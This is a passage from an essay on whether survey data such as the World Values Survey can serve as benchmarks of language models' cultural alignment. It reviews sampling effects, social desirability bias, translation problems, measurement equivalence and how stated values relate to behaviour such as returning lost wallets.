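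Repeated sampling can greatly change a result. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, asked small open-weight models to reason before answering questions from the World Values Survey. When Mistral 7B always took the most probable next word, its mean squared difference from American answers was 0.188. When it chose words with some randomness, the difference fell to 0.022. Germany and Iran differ by 0.069 on the same measure, so the sampling procedure determines whether the model appears further from Americans than Iranians are from Germans, or fairly close to them. Libovický found that a stable estimate took about 100 samples, while many earlier studies used between one and ten.

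Daryani and colleagues asked for each forecast of a population's answer shares ten times and averaged the results. They chose this over sampling individual answers because variation between a model's runs need not resemble variation between people. Libovický treats each sampled conversation as comparable to a respondent, which is a stronger assumption.

The evidence favours Daryani and colleagues on this point. People's opinions come in combinations, and Libovický found that even the setup with the best average match did not reproduce them. Its correlations between answers differed from the human pattern much more than any two countries' patterns differed from each other. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, tested this person by person. They had six models simulate Americans answering 100 World Values Survey questions, then measured how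 far each real respondent was from the nearest simulated one. Their score divides this distance for the worst-matched respondents by the same distance between real people, so a second human sample would score about 1.

The models scored between 1.20 and 1.28. After Kumagae and Kaneko adjusted the simulated answers so that the totals for every question matched the human totals, the scores were still between 1.13 and 1.15. The simulated population didn't cover some combinations of views that real people held, even though a question-by-question comparison would have shown almost no difference between the two groups.

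Averaging a model's answers over repeated runs removes only errors that vary between runs. If a model favours the first option, averaging a thousand runs with the options in the same order will preserve that bias, so researchers also have to vary the order. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) adds that using more prompts doesn't settle whether the model understands the question. Asking the model to forecast a population's answers avoids part of that difficulty, but doesn't reveal the model's own view.

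Even a perfectly stable forecast of survey answers leaves out whatever the human answers leave out. For example, a model could predict the Enugu survey exactly, on every run and under every wording, and a driver who relied on the forecast would still reach the checkpoint without banknotes ready.

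## Social desirability: when respondents give the acceptable answer

The second premise was that respondents answer candidly. Often they instead give answers that make them look good, to others or to themselves, which is called social desirability bias. At least three mechanisms can produce this bias, and a remedy for one may not address another.

Some respondents knowingly change their answers to make a better impression on the interviewer. A man who last went to church at Easter may remember this but would rather not tell a stranger on the telephone. If this were the only source of social desirability bias, researchers could remove most of the bias by letting people answer alone on a screen.

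Others answer according to how they see themselves. A woman who thinks of herself as a churchgoer may hear "How often do you attend services?" as a question about what kind of person she is, and answer that question truthfully. She isn't trying to deceive anyone, so removing the interviewer has little effect on her answer.

Still others hide a view because it is risky to state. The economist Timur Kuran called this preference falsification in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). People misrepresent what they want under social pressure, and everyone who does so makes public opinion look more unanimous, which adds to the pressure on the rest.

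### Checking reported attendance

Nobody can look up whether a respondent truly thinks that bribery is never justifiable. Religious attendance, which the World Values Survey and many other surveys ask about, is easier to check because it happens at a known place and time. Polls show only how often respondents say they attend, not how often they do, as Lohr (2025) points out in *How Many People Attend Religious Services?*, so researchers have turned to other records.

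Brenner (2011), in *Exceptional behavior or exceptional identity?*, compared answers to ordinary survey questions with time diaries in 14 countries over four decades. In a time diary, people list what they did on a particular day. The diary doesn't ask about religion, so they have little reason to think about whether they are religious.

*Pray tell* (2010), a University of Michigan summary of the study, reports that religious attendance in the United States was about 35 to 45 percent in surveys but 24 or 25 percent in diaries from the study's last decade. The gap between the two methods was 10 to 18 points in the United States and similar in Canada. Outside North America, the largest gaps were in Catholic countries, but even in Ireland, where attendance was high, the gap was only about 4 to 8 points.

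Surveys and diaries usually come from different people, but in 2005 the Canadian General Social Survey collected both in the same telephone call, with the diary near the beginning and the question about church attendance near the end. Brenner's *Identity as a Determinant of the Overreporting of Church Attendance in Canada* (2012) looks at respondents whose diary covered a Sunday. Of the 551 who said they attended at least weekly, 309 had no service in their diary. Some of them had surely just missed a week or gone on a Saturday. But even if a quarter of the 309 had answered accurately, 42 percent of the 551 would still have exaggerated their attendance.

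The people who exaggerated fit the identity explanation. The odds of overreporting were 47 times as high among respondents who called their religious beliefs very important as among those who gave them little or no importance. But among people who claimed weekly attendance, the importance of religion did not distinguish those whose diaries confirmed the claim from those whose diaries didn't.

Brenner's *Testing the veracity of self-reported religious practice in the Muslim world* (2014) found a similar pattern in three mostly Muslim societies. People in Pakistan, the Palestinian territories and Turkey reported more prayer in surveys than in diaries. In an interview carried by New Hampshire Public Radio (2014), Brenner said that people who exaggerate prayer there and people who exaggerate churchgoing in the United States both consider religion important in their daily lives. Pew Research Center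 notes that women overreported prayer more than men in Turkey and the Palestinian territories but not in Pakistan, so the bias can also distort comparisons between men and women.

### With and without an interviewer

In 2013, PRRI, an American institute that polls on religion, tried to isolate the interviewer's effect by asking the same questions of 2,002 adults by telephone and 2,317 online. PRRI's *Catholics and white mainline Protestants most likely religious groups to exaggerate church attendance* reports that 36 percent claimed at least weekly attendance by telephone and 31 percent online. The share who said they seldom or never attended was 30 percent by telephone and 43 percent online. Even among people with no religious affiliation, that share was 73 percent by telephone and 91 percent online.

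The two samples may have differed in more than candour. When the General Social Survey, a long-running American study, moved from face-to-face interviews to the web during the pandemic, its response rate fell to 17 percent. *Switch to Web-Based Surveys During COVID-19 Pandemic Left Out the Most Religious* (Schnabel, Bock and Hout, 2024) showed that much of the apparent decline in religion arose because the most religious people had become less likely to respond. Pew Research Center avoided this problem by randomly assigning about 3,000 members of one panel to telephone or web. Most answers about religion were similar in both groups, although web respondents were somewhat more likely to say they seldom or never attended services.

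The interviewer therefore seems to explain only part of the American gap, and PRRI's online figure of 31 percent is still above what diaries record. People also exaggerate when they answer alone. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Survey Self-Reports?* (Brenner and DeLamater, 2016) asked students in a web survey how many of the past seven days they had exercised at campus gyms. The students reported 1.74 days on average, while the gyms' entry records showed 1.08. Over the next five days, the same students texted updates about whatever they were doing. Their texts mentioned 0.92 days at the gym and the records showed 0.85, a difference small enough to be chance. Among students who had not been to the gym, those who claimed to have gone considered exercise more important than did those who admitted staying away.

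### Two million phones

The largest gap comes from phone data. In *Religious Worship Attendance in America*, Pope (2024) tracked about 2.1 million American smartphones from April 2019 to February 2020 and counted visits to places of worship on each religion's main day of worship. Five percent of the phones' owners attended weekly, while about 22 percent of Americans say they do.

Pope counted people as weekly attenders if they went in at least 36 of the 47 weeks. He calls this threshold generous, but someone who went three Sundays in four would make about 35 visits and just miss it. When he counted visits on any day of the week, the share rose to 9 percent. He considers that figure too high because it includes parents who take children to a preschool in a church building.

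Location data have other weaknesses:

- Some worshippers leave their phones at home. In a survey Pope ran, 87 percent of attenders said they always or almost always take them, but Orthodox Jews don't use phones on the Sabbath.
- Congregations that meet in schools or rented rooms are hard to detect. The location database also lacked many churches, which Pope corrected for by weighting.
- The sample was somewhat wealthier than the country. It predicted attendance at baseball games almost exactly but undercounted basketball crowds by about 30 percent.
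- A phone's location can't separate worship from a funeral or a concert. This partly explains why 73 percent of owners entered a place of worship at least once, although only 46 percent of Americans say they attend a service in a given year.

Comparing 5 percent with 22 percent probably also makes Americans look less truthful than they are, because the comparison depends so heavily on how regularly people attend. Turnout in an ordinary week is a fairer test. If everyone who claims weekly attendance went, turnout would be at least 22 percent. Phone data put it at about 14 percent of the population, and the American Time Use Survey, a diary study, found 19 percent attending on a typical Sunday in 2019. Reported attendance is too high on every comparison, but the size of the gap depends on which record is used, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use phone data as a benchmark's target.

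### A bias that differs between countries

Brenner's results show that people exaggerate their attendance more in some countries than in others, so surveys distort the differences between countries as well as the level of attendance. American attendance looks exceptional in surveys, but in diaries it is close to that of several European countries.

This distortion carries over into survey-based benchmarks. Suppose a model's answers to a yes-or-no question exactly matched the true share of people in each country who attend religious services weekly. The model would get a Wasserstein score of 0.85 in a country where the survey figure was 15 points too high, and 1.00 in a country where respondents reported accurately. A researcher might conclude that the model represented the second country better, although it was equally accurate for both.

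A survey that overstates how many people attend church may still show fairly well which groups attend more. *Investigating the Effect of Bias in Survey Measures of Church Attendance*, another of Brenner's comparisons across 14 countries, found that the usual demographic predictors of attendance correlate strongly with both the survey and the diary measures.

### Asking without making anyone answer

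Most questions in value surveys ask for opinions, which no diary or entry record can confirm. For opinions that people may be afraid to state, researchers use list experiments, in which respondents say how many statements on a list apply to them but never which ones. A small invented example shows how this works:

1. A researcher divides 1,000 people at random into two groups of 500.
2. The first group gets three harmless statements, such as "I own a bicycle", "I have relatives abroad" and "I follow football". On average, 1.4 of them apply.
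3. The second group gets the same three statements plus "I support the president". The average is now 2.0.
4. Because chance decided who went into which group, the harmless statements should contribute about 1.4 in both. The remaining 0.6 must come from the fourth statement, so about 60 percent support the president.
5. If 80 percent say they support him when asked directly, about 20 percent of the population may be hiding their opposition.

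This protection makes the estimate less precise. If the standard deviation of the counts is 0.9, the estimate of 60 percent has a margin of error of about 11 points either way, compared with 3 points if all 1,000 people were asked directly. The design also doesn't protect a person in the second group to whom nothing on the list applies, because an honest answer of zero reveals that he is an opponent. And it works only if the fourth statement doesn't change how people count the other three.

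Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues ran list experiments in Russia in early 2015 for *Is Putin's Popularity Real?* (2017). They estimated support for Vladimir Putin at about 80 percent, within 10 points of what people said when asked directly. Their later experiments, from late 2020 to mid-2022, gave estimates 10 to 20 points below the direct answers. But estimates from trial lists about subjects nobody had reason to lie about were also too low. Respondents seem to undercount the items on longer lists, so Frye and colleagues could not tell how much of the gap was concealment.

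The gap in China was larger. *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (Carter, Carter and Schick, 2024) found that more than 90 percent of respondents said they supported the Communist Party when asked directly, while list experiments put support between 50 and 70 percent. Undercounting could have widened this gap too, though it would have to be severe to explain all of it. The World Values Survey asks people in both countries how much confidence they have in their government, so its respondents may be concealing some of the same opposition.

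### Saudi men and women's work

When people keep their views to themselves, their neighbours misjudge those views too. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, brought together 500 young married men in Riyadh in sessions of about 30. In private, 87 percent agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. About three quarters underestimated how many others in their session agreed.

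The researchers told a random half of them the true figure. Every man then chose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. Of the men told the figure, 32 percent chose the service, compared with 23 percent of the others. Three to five months later, 16 percent of the informed men's wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6 percent of the other men's wives.

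The men's private opinions were the same in both halves, so the difference came from what they believed about other men. A confidential survey would have recorded overwhelming support for women working, but much less if the men had instead given the answer they thought others approved of. The first result would have been more accurate about their opinions, but their mistaken belief would have been a better guide to why so few had helped their wives look for work.

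### The acceptable answer as evidence of a norm

A defender of survey-based benchmarks can reply that the acceptable answer is worth knowing. If Americans exaggerate their churchgoing because they feel they ought to go, the exaggeration is evidence of an injunctive norm. Robert P. Jones, PRRI's chief executive, interprets his institute's results this way.

The argument is reasonable when respondents are trying to make a good impression on their own community. A villager who tells a university researcher that girls should stay in school may be guessing what universities approve of. Even respondents who answer with their neighbours in mind reveal only what they believe their neighbours approve of, and the Saudi men were wrong about that. Such beliefs still influence conduct, so a benchmark could reasonably test whether a model knows them, but it would have to keep them separate from what people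 actually approve of.

The argument is weaker for the other two mechanisms. In Canada, people who considered religion very important were far more likely to exaggerate, so their answers may reflect a personal ideal more than a standard the whole country shares. When people hide dissent from a government, their answers show what they think it might punish, even though their neighbours may privately approve of the dissent.

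Even when the argument holds, the survey total is hard to interpret. When 36 percent of Americans claim weekly attendance, some do attend and others say they do because they feel they should, so the figure measures neither the share who attend nor the share who think people should. To measure the norm, a researcher has to ask respondents what others approve of, as Hoffmann and Patel did in Nigeria and Bursztyn and colleagues did in Riyadh. A benchmark built on the unadjusted total tests whether a model can predict what people in a country tell interviewers, which is a separate question from whether it should advise them according to their aspirations.

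### The same bias in language models

Like human respondents, models lean towards acceptable answers. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) gave models a 100-item questionnaire on the Big Five personality traits (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, openness and neuroticism) and varied the number of items in each prompt. When GPT-4 received 20 items at a time instead of one, its scores rose on the first four traits and fell on neuroticism. The average change was 0.82 points on a five-point scale, or 1.20 standard deviations of human scores.

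The models probably shifted their answers because they recognised the test. Given only five items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified a personality survey more than 90 percent of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking one had about the same effect as asking five questions at once. When Salecha and colleagues reversed the wording of every item, the shift fell by about half, so a habit of agreeing with statements can't be the whole cause.

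Those experiments date from 2023. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) tested nine newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model played 50 characters with known personalities, first answering honestly and then trying to make the best possible impression. On ordinary rating scales, every model shifted in the desirable direction on all five traits. When the models instead had to choose between pairs of statements that were about equally flattering, only 4 of the 45 shifts remained statistically significant, but the answers reflected the characters' personalities somewhat less accurately. Because the models were told to make a good impression, the experiment shows that they can tell which answers do that, but not that they choose those answers unprompted.

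In *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models answer 406 questions as people with real respondents' demographic profiles. The questions came from the World Values Survey, two American surveys and a study of decisions under risk. On the questions prone to social desirability bias, every model chose the approved answer more often than the human respondents did, without being prompted to. The average shift was small, about a quarter of a step on a four-option question. But the human answers presumably contain some of this bias already, so the models add to it.

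Li and colleagues trace the lean to post-training, when developers teach a model to be helpful and harmless. In the Qwen2.5 family, a broader measure covering several kinds of benevolent answer rose after instruction training at four of the five sizes tested. Asking three models to predict a person's answer, instead of answering as that person, reduced the lean without removing it. The study did not vary whether the models could tell they were answering a survey, so it doesn't show that recognising the test caused the lean.

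For a cultural benchmark, it also matters whose idea of an acceptable answer the model has learned. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025), which simulated respondents to an American election survey, classified answer options by social desirability. On every item with a desirable and an undesirable side, the desirable answer was also the more left-leaning one, so social desirability bias and a left-leaning political bias would produce the same responses. A model with this bias would probably match surveys better in places where respondents share the same idea of an acceptable answer than in places where they don't.

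Vignettes, a standard way of making people more candid, may not work on models. They are short descriptions of a person or situation that vary many details at once, which makes it less obvious what the researcher is studying. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (Weeber, Hinz and colleagues, 2026) included one in which the reader is a landlord deciding whether to invite an applicant to view a property. On a five-point scale, German respondents rated trans women about 0.2 points lower than men who are not trans. All six instruction-tuned models rated trans women at least as high as those men.

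On a multiple-choice test about people in ambiguous situations, the models still tended to pick the stereotyped answer, so their bias had not simply disappeared. Weeber and colleagues suspect that words such as "trans" trigger responses learned in post-training, though they did not test this directly. If they are right, turning a survey question into a realistic situation could make people answer more candidly while a model still gave the socially acceptable answer.

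## Translation, and the local standards people use to answer

Translation can change a survey question, so two people who both answer candidly may be answering different questions. The World Values Survey includes an item on whether casual sex is justifiable. According to *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025), a study of ten language models, the official German translation describes this as sex with frequently changing partners in fleeting relationships, while the Arabic one describes it as sex outside a formal or marital relationship. Someone who approves of unmarried couples but not of one-night stands would have to answer the two versions differently.

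The third premise was that questions mean the same thing everywhere. It can fail because a translator changed the question, because a language has no close counterpart for a concept, or because people in different countries use the same rating scale differently. Better translation would fix only the first.

### Wording that changes the question

Some translation errors are simple mistakes. Survey guidelines from the University of Michigan describe a country whose translators wrote "healthy" where the original had "wealthy", and other countries that shared the language copied the mistake. Elsewhere, "wanting a job" became "waiting for a job". If a researcher prompted a model in English to answer the wealth question for a country with the first error, the model could judge local views of wealth correctly and still lose points, because its answers would be compared with people's answers about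 health.

Other differences are deliberate. In the World Values Survey's fifth wave, the master questionnaire had one question about religious practice for "Islamic societies" and another for everywhere else, apparently because Muslim women don't have to attend a mosque. The dataset stores the answers to both as a single variable. *"Church attendance" question in WVS-5* (Rudnev, 2016) examines how national teams handled this. One questionnaire asked Muslims about going to the mosque, although the master version recommended asking about prayer, and asked non-Muslims the usual question about services. The dataset doesn't record who answered which question. Rudnev relied partly on machine translation, so the exact wording of the mosque question is uncertain.

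Translations also change over time. In 2014, the sociologist Charles Kurzman argued that some of the large recent shifts in the World Values Survey's data probably came partly from new translations that led respondents to interpret the questions differently. The University of Michigan's *Inglehart cited in story on perceived translational issues in World Values Survey* summarises the article, which praised the survey but recommended revisiting some analyses without the bad data. The article also quoted Ronald Inglehart, the survey's director, as saying that new values emerge when younger generations grow up in significantly different conditions from earlier ones.

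Inglehart's account of changing values is compatible with translation effects, but the two should produce different patterns in the answers. Generational change should appear gradually, as younger people replace older ones, while a new translation could shift the answers of every age group between one survey wave and the next.

A country may keep a slightly inaccurate translation of a question so that its results remain comparable with its earlier ones. The Michigan guidelines report that two other large programmes, the European Social Survey and the International Social Survey Programme, change an existing translation only when they consider it absolutely necessary, for example because it contains a clear error or people no longer understand it. Even a minor change can affect answers in unknown ways, so the guidelines advise caution about improvements that are desirable but not essential.

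Surveys of the same country can also disagree for reasons that have little to do with wording. Glas and Kostenko (2024), in *We have come a long way and we have a long way to go*, compared 16 World Values Survey samples from Arab countries with 16 from the Arab Barometer, a regional survey, most from the same or consecutive years. They examined trust in people, trust in the police, and support for gender equality in education and politics. In 17 percent of their tests, which groups a researcher would conclude were more trusting or more egalitarian depended entirely on the survey used.

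The two surveys' answers differed least on trust in people, the question whose wording differed most. On average, about 9 percent of respondents would have had to change their answer to make the two surveys agree, compared with 16 or 17 percent for the other three attitudes. This may be partly because the question about trust in people had only two answer options, while the others had four. But answers about the police still differed substantially, even though both surveys used the same Arabic word where one English questionnaire has "trust" and the other "confidence". Glas and Kostenko also adjusted for differences between the samples and removed suspiciously similar interviews, but neither step explained much of the disagreement.

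This limits how precisely anyone should read an alignment score. A model that exactly reproduced the Arab Barometer's answers about trust in people would get an average Wasserstein score of only about 0.91 against the World Values Survey.

### "God" and "most people"

Even a careful translator may have no good word for a concept. A survey in China that Pew bought from the polling company Horizonkey used *Shangdi* for "God". ChinaFile's *Chinese Atheists?* explains that the word referred to a supreme deity in pre-Christian China, but Jesuit missionaries adopted it in the sixteenth century, and people now associate it with the God of the Abrahamic religions, especially Protestant Christianity. Pew's director of international survey research replied that the translation reasonably conveyed the idea of a supreme god or being.

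Both descriptions may be right, but the difficulty would remain. A person who makes offerings to ancestors or local deities could truthfully deny believing in *Shangdi*, and a reader of the English results might count that person as an atheist. A longer translation that mentioned other gods would avoid this, but respondents would then be answering a different question from the one Americans were asked.

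A concept can also vary when every word has an obvious translation. The World Values Survey's standard question on trust is whether "most people can be trusted" or one needs to be very careful in dealing with people. Some respondents may take "most people" to mean neighbours and colleagues, others to mean strangers. Social scientists call the range of people a respondent has in mind the radius of trust, and Delhey, Newton and Welzel found that it differs by country.

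Suppose that in each of two countries, 80 percent of people trust their neighbours and 30 percent trust strangers. If everyone in the first country takes "most people" in the survey question to mean neighbours, and everyone in the second takes it to mean strangers, measured trust will be 80 percent in the first and 30 percent in the second. A model could match both figures and seem to have learned a large difference in trust that doesn't exist.

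Researchers can check for this problem by also asking about particular groups, such as neighbours or people of another nationality, and seeing which of those answers correlate with the answer to the general question. They can also compare answers with behaviour, such as how often people return a lost wallet.

### Rating oneself against the neighbours

Many questions ask people to place themselves on a scale, and to do so they need a point of comparison. An office worker who always arrives five minutes late may seem punctual if colleagues arrive half an hour late, but careless if they arrive early. If people rate themselves against those around them, equal ratings in two countries can mean different things, a distortion called the reference-group effect.

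Heine, Buchtel and Norenzayan (2008), in *What Do Cross-National Comparisons of Personality Traits Tell Us?*, looked for the effect of local standards in ratings of conscientiousness, the tendency to be orderly, responsible and hard-working. They compared countries' average ratings with markers that don't depend on self-image, such as how fast postal workers served customers, how accurate the clocks in public banks were, and how long people lived. Countries where people rated themselves as more conscientious tended to do worse on these markers. Ratings by people who knew the respondents did not track the markers either, but beliefs about what a country's people are typically like (perceptions of national character) tracked them closely.

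The reference-group effect would explain this pattern. People who rate themselves or a friend probably compare that person with others nearby, while people who describe a whole nation have to compare it with other nations. But perceptions of national character may also follow the markers because people who live with slow post and unreliable clocks conclude that their compatriots are careless.

Mõttus, Allik and Realo (2010), in *An Attempt to Validate National Mean Scores of Conscientiousness*, questioned the markers themselves. Only a few people look after bank clocks, and they may not resemble the rest of the population. A relationship that holds among individuals can also reverse among countries; for example, unhappy people are more likely to consider suicide, but suicide rates are higher in happier countries. Mõttus and colleagues compared average conscientiousness with 18 measures of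 health, religion, wealth, corruption and government. It was related to most of them, but its components, such as orderliness and perceived competence, had very different relationships with them. They acknowledged that their predictions about these relationships were somewhat arbitrary, which is also a reason not to treat the bank clocks as decisive.

A more direct test uses anchoring vignettes, in which respondents rate fictional people on the same scale they use to rate themselves. Everyone reads about the same people, so respondents in countries with stricter standards should rate them lower. In *Comparability of Self-Reported Conscientiousness Across 21 Countries* (Mõttus, Allik and colleagues, 2012), respondents rated 30 such people. The ratings were fairly similar everywhere, and correcting for the small differences hardly changed the countries' ranking. This is evidence against large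 differences in standards between countries, at least for conscientiousness. But the respondents were all university students, who may share standards that other people in their countries don't. They may also have judged the fictional people by a general standard while comparing themselves with their friends.

The same data supported a rival explanation, that people in some countries choose the ends of a scale more readily. Suppose that in two countries 80 percent of people consider themselves organised and 20 percent don't. In the first, people answer 4 or 2 on a five-point scale, and the average is 3.6. In the second, they answer 5 or 1, and the average is 4.2. The second country looks more conscientious, although the same share of people in each call themselves organised.

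This bias raises averages when most people rate themselves favourably, as they usually do. *The Effect of Response Style on Self-Reported Conscientiousness Across 20 Countries* (Mõttus, Allik and colleagues, 2012) used the vignettes to measure how often 2,965 students in 22 samples chose extreme and neutral options. These habits differed between samples and correlated with average self-ratings. Correcting for them changed the ranking of countries and how well it predicted outside measures.

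For conscientiousness, the evidence for differences in scale use is better than the evidence for local standards. Either would be a problem for a survey-based benchmark. Schwartz's portrait questions invite people to compare themselves with others, and the ten-point "justifiable" questions leave plenty of room for differences in scale use. A model that learned to give Nigerians' ratings might be reproducing how they use a scale as well as what they think of bribery.

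### When countries' answers are comparable

Survey researchers test for some of these problems under the name of measurement equivalence. The idea is that people with the same underlying value should give the same answers on average, whichever country they live in. For each question and country, the usual model is

answer = a + b × value + error

Here a is the answer expected from someone whose value score is zero, and b is how strongly the answer responds to the value. Davidov and De Beuckelaer (2010), in *How Harmful are Survey Translations?*, describe three levels of equivalence:

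- Configural: the same questions measure the same value in each country, but a and b can differ.
- Metric: b is the same everywhere, so researchers can compare how values relate to other things, such as age or voting.
- Scalar: a and b are both the same everywhere, so researchers can also compare countries' averages.

If a question's intercept, a, is half a point higher in one country, perhaps because the translation sounds milder, that country's average answer will be half a point higher even if its people hold the same values as people elsewhere. Distances on the Inglehart–Welzel map are differences between averages, so they need the strictest level of measurement invariance, which requires equal intercepts across countries.

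That level is rarely met when a comparison involves several countries and translated questions. Davidov and De Beuckelaer tested 21 of Schwartz's items in two rounds of the European Social Survey and found more equivalence between countries that shared a language than between those that didn't. They also describe an earlier study of one multinational company's employees, in which scalar equivalence held across Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States but failed whenever a comparison mixed languages. Translation may not be the only cause, because countries that share a language often have much else in common.

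Researchers disagree about how much such failures matter. Alemán and Woods questioned whether value scores from the World Values Survey are comparable across countries. Welzel and Inglehart replied that failing a statistical test of equivalence matters less if country averages relate to other facts about those countries as theory predicts.

That reply is more persuasive for a broad index than for a survey-based benchmark. In an index, one question may give too high a score and another too low a score, so their errors can partly cancel. An alignment score averages distances, which are never negative, so a model that is right about people's values can lose points on both questions. Many benchmarks also use single questions on unrelated topics, but the tests require several questions about the same value.

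### A second translation for the model

When researchers prompt a model in another language, they usually have to translate more than the survey question. *LLMs and Cultural Values* used 39 questions from the World Values Survey and 24 from Hofstede's questionnaire in 11 languages. It paired each language with one country, except Arabic, which it paired with Egypt or a group of Arab countries. Most questions had official translations, but the team had to turn them into prompts and translate the answering instructions. Native speakers checked the translated prompts. Ten models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gave 332,640 responses in late 2024 and April 2025.

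Models often gave no opinion when asked a plain question in the local language. They switched between answering as a person and as an AI, so GPT-4 sometimes rated leisure very important and sometimes not at all important, explaining in the second case that it doesn't need any. Without an instruction to answer as a human, GPT-4 gave a usable answer 91 percent of the time in English and 36 percent in Persian.

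The researchers therefore compared three prompts that did specify a point of view. For each question, they measured whether a model's answers rose and fell across the 11 countries as people's did. A correlation of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means no relationship.

| Prompt | World Values Survey questions | Hofstede's dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Local language, answer as a human | 0.23 | 0.10 |
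| Local language, answer as a person of the named nationality | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| English, answer as a person of the named nationality | 0.44 | 0.53 |

Changing the language shifted the models' answers about as much as naming a nationality did, but much less reliably towards the answers of people who speak that language. When the models answered in Turkish as a generic human, the pattern of their answers across questions had a correlation of 0.28 with Turkish respondents' answers and 0.67 with German respondents'. Telling the models in Turkish to answer as a Turkish person changed these correlations to 0.43 and 0.62, so their answers were still closer to those of German respondents. Whichever company had developed the models, their answers generally matched those of people in Germany, the Netherlands, the United States and Japan best.

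The models also understated some of the largest disagreements between countries. On whether homosexuality is justifiable, the standard deviation between countries was 59 percent of the average for human respondents, but 10 percent for models answering in local languages as generic humans.

English worked best once the prompt named a nationality. This is surprising because only the local-language prompts used the wording that respondents had heard, so they should have done better if wording were the main obstacle. A more likely explanation is that much of the models' information about other countries comes from English text, including reports of survey results.

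Such text often describes a country from outside, and some answers were caricatures. When asked to answer as a Dutch person about an ideal job, Gemini 1.5 Pro described leading bicycle tours past windmills, tulips and cheese factories. When answering as a Russian, Llama 3.1 sometimes began with "Comrade". These results concern survey questions, and local-language prompts may work differently for everyday norms.

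Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, examined whether better language skills improve cultural alignment. They tested three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and three OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o, in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese. They asked each model to imagine surveying random people on a topic, without naming a country, and to write down the replies. GPT-3.5 Turbo labelled each reply as for or against, and the researchers compared the shares in favour with survey results.

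Among the Gemma models, those with better scores on language tests also matched the surveys better in all four languages. Among the OpenAI models, this was true only in English, with no clear relationship in Danish or Portuguese and a negative one in Dutch. In Dutch, five of the six models gave answers that matched Americans better than Dutch people, and in Danish, three of the six matched Americans better than Danes. None showed this bias in Portuguese. With only three models in each family, one unusual model could change any of these patterns, and newer models may behave differently.

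A model's consistency on repeated questions predicted its match with the surveys better than its language skills did. Part of this is a statistical effect, since low reliability limits any correlation, but it also means that some of what looks like poor cultural fit in these languages is noise in the model's answers.

Rystrøm and colleagues left nationality out of their prompts because users seldom state it, which makes the prompts closer to ordinary use. But the language of a prompt is weak evidence of where its writer lives. A prompt in Portuguese could come from Lisbon or São Paulo, and a driver in Enugu who asks about the next checkpoint in English may give the model no sign that the question comes from Nigeria.

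## How far stated values go with what populations do

The fourth premise was that stated values correspond to conduct. A single practice in Nigeria can't show how often the two diverge. The best evidence that surveys capture something about conduct comes from *What Do Cross-Country Surveys Tell Us About Social Capital?* (Tannenbaum, Cohn and colleagues, 2025), which compared countries' survey answers with how often people reported a lost wallet to its owner.

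### Seventeen thousand wallets

Between 2013 and 2016, experimenters took 17,303 wallets to banks, cultural venues, post offices, hotels and public offices in 355 cities across 40 countries. They gave each one to a front-desk worker, said they had found it on the street, asked the worker to take care of it, and left without a receipt. The wallets were transparent card cases containing a key, a shopping list in the local language and three business cards with an invented local man's name. Some also held money, usually the equivalent of $13.45. Each wallet had its own email address, so the researchers could tell whether anyone wrote to the owner within 100 days.

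The workers presumably did not know that anyone was studying them. Countries ranked similarly by return rate whether the wallets held $13.45 or no money, with a rank correlation of 0.939. Fewer wallets came back in cities with more signs of dishonesty, such as tax cheating and corruption, with a correlation of −0.37 across 24 American cities and −0.69 across 16 Italian ones.

Tannenbaum and colleagues correlated the countries' reporting rates with eight survey measures, each covering 35 to 39 of the countries. The World Values Survey figures also include data from its European counterpart.

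| Survey | What respondents answered | Correlation with wallet reporting |
|---|---|---|
| World Risk Poll | How likely a stranger is to return a small lost item | 0.65 |
| World Values Survey | Whether tolerance and respect for others is among the most important things for children to learn | 0.61 |
| World Values Survey | Whether most people can be trusted | 0.60 |
| Moral Foundations Questionnaire | How far they put fairness and rights above loyalty and hierarchy | 0.46 |
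| World Values Survey | How wrong it is to claim benefits unduly, dodge fares or accept bribes | 0.39 |
| Global Preferences Survey | Whether they return favours | 0.05 |
| Global Preferences Survey | Whether they assume people have only the best intentions | 0.02 |
| Global Preferences Survey | Whether they give to good causes | −0.21 |

The World Values Survey's questions on trust and on children's upbringing predicted wallet reporting almost as well as a question about lost property did. Random error in the measures probably hides some of the relationship. When the researchers corrected for it in the 30 countries where they could, the correlation with trust rose from 0.58 to 0.69.

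With a correlation of 0.6, trust predicts a country's reporting rate only loosely. Reporting rates had a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points between countries, which is roughly the typical error in guessing a country's rate without knowing anything about it. Knowing what share of its people trust others would reduce that error to about 16 points.

The two questions about other people, on trust and on lost items, record what respondents expect strangers to do, so they aren't about values either. People who live among honest strangers have good reason to expect honesty. The question about children does record a stated value, and it did just as well. But the questions about cheating and bribery, which come closest to what people usually mean by a moral value, accounted for only about 15 percent of the variation in reporting rates. One possible reason is that nearly everyone condemns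 such things. In Britain, Poland and the United States, 89 percent of respondents called keeping a lost wallet inappropriate, so disapproval can't do much to distinguish people who return wallets from people who don't.

The questions' wording gave little indication of which ones would correlate with wallet reporting. Two of them measure trust, yet one had a correlation of 0.60 with wallet reporting and the other 0.02. The weaker question's developers had chosen it because it predicted behaviour in a laboratory game, in which a player decides whether to hand money to a stranger who may or may not return some. Willingness to take that risk is apparently different from living among people who return wallets.

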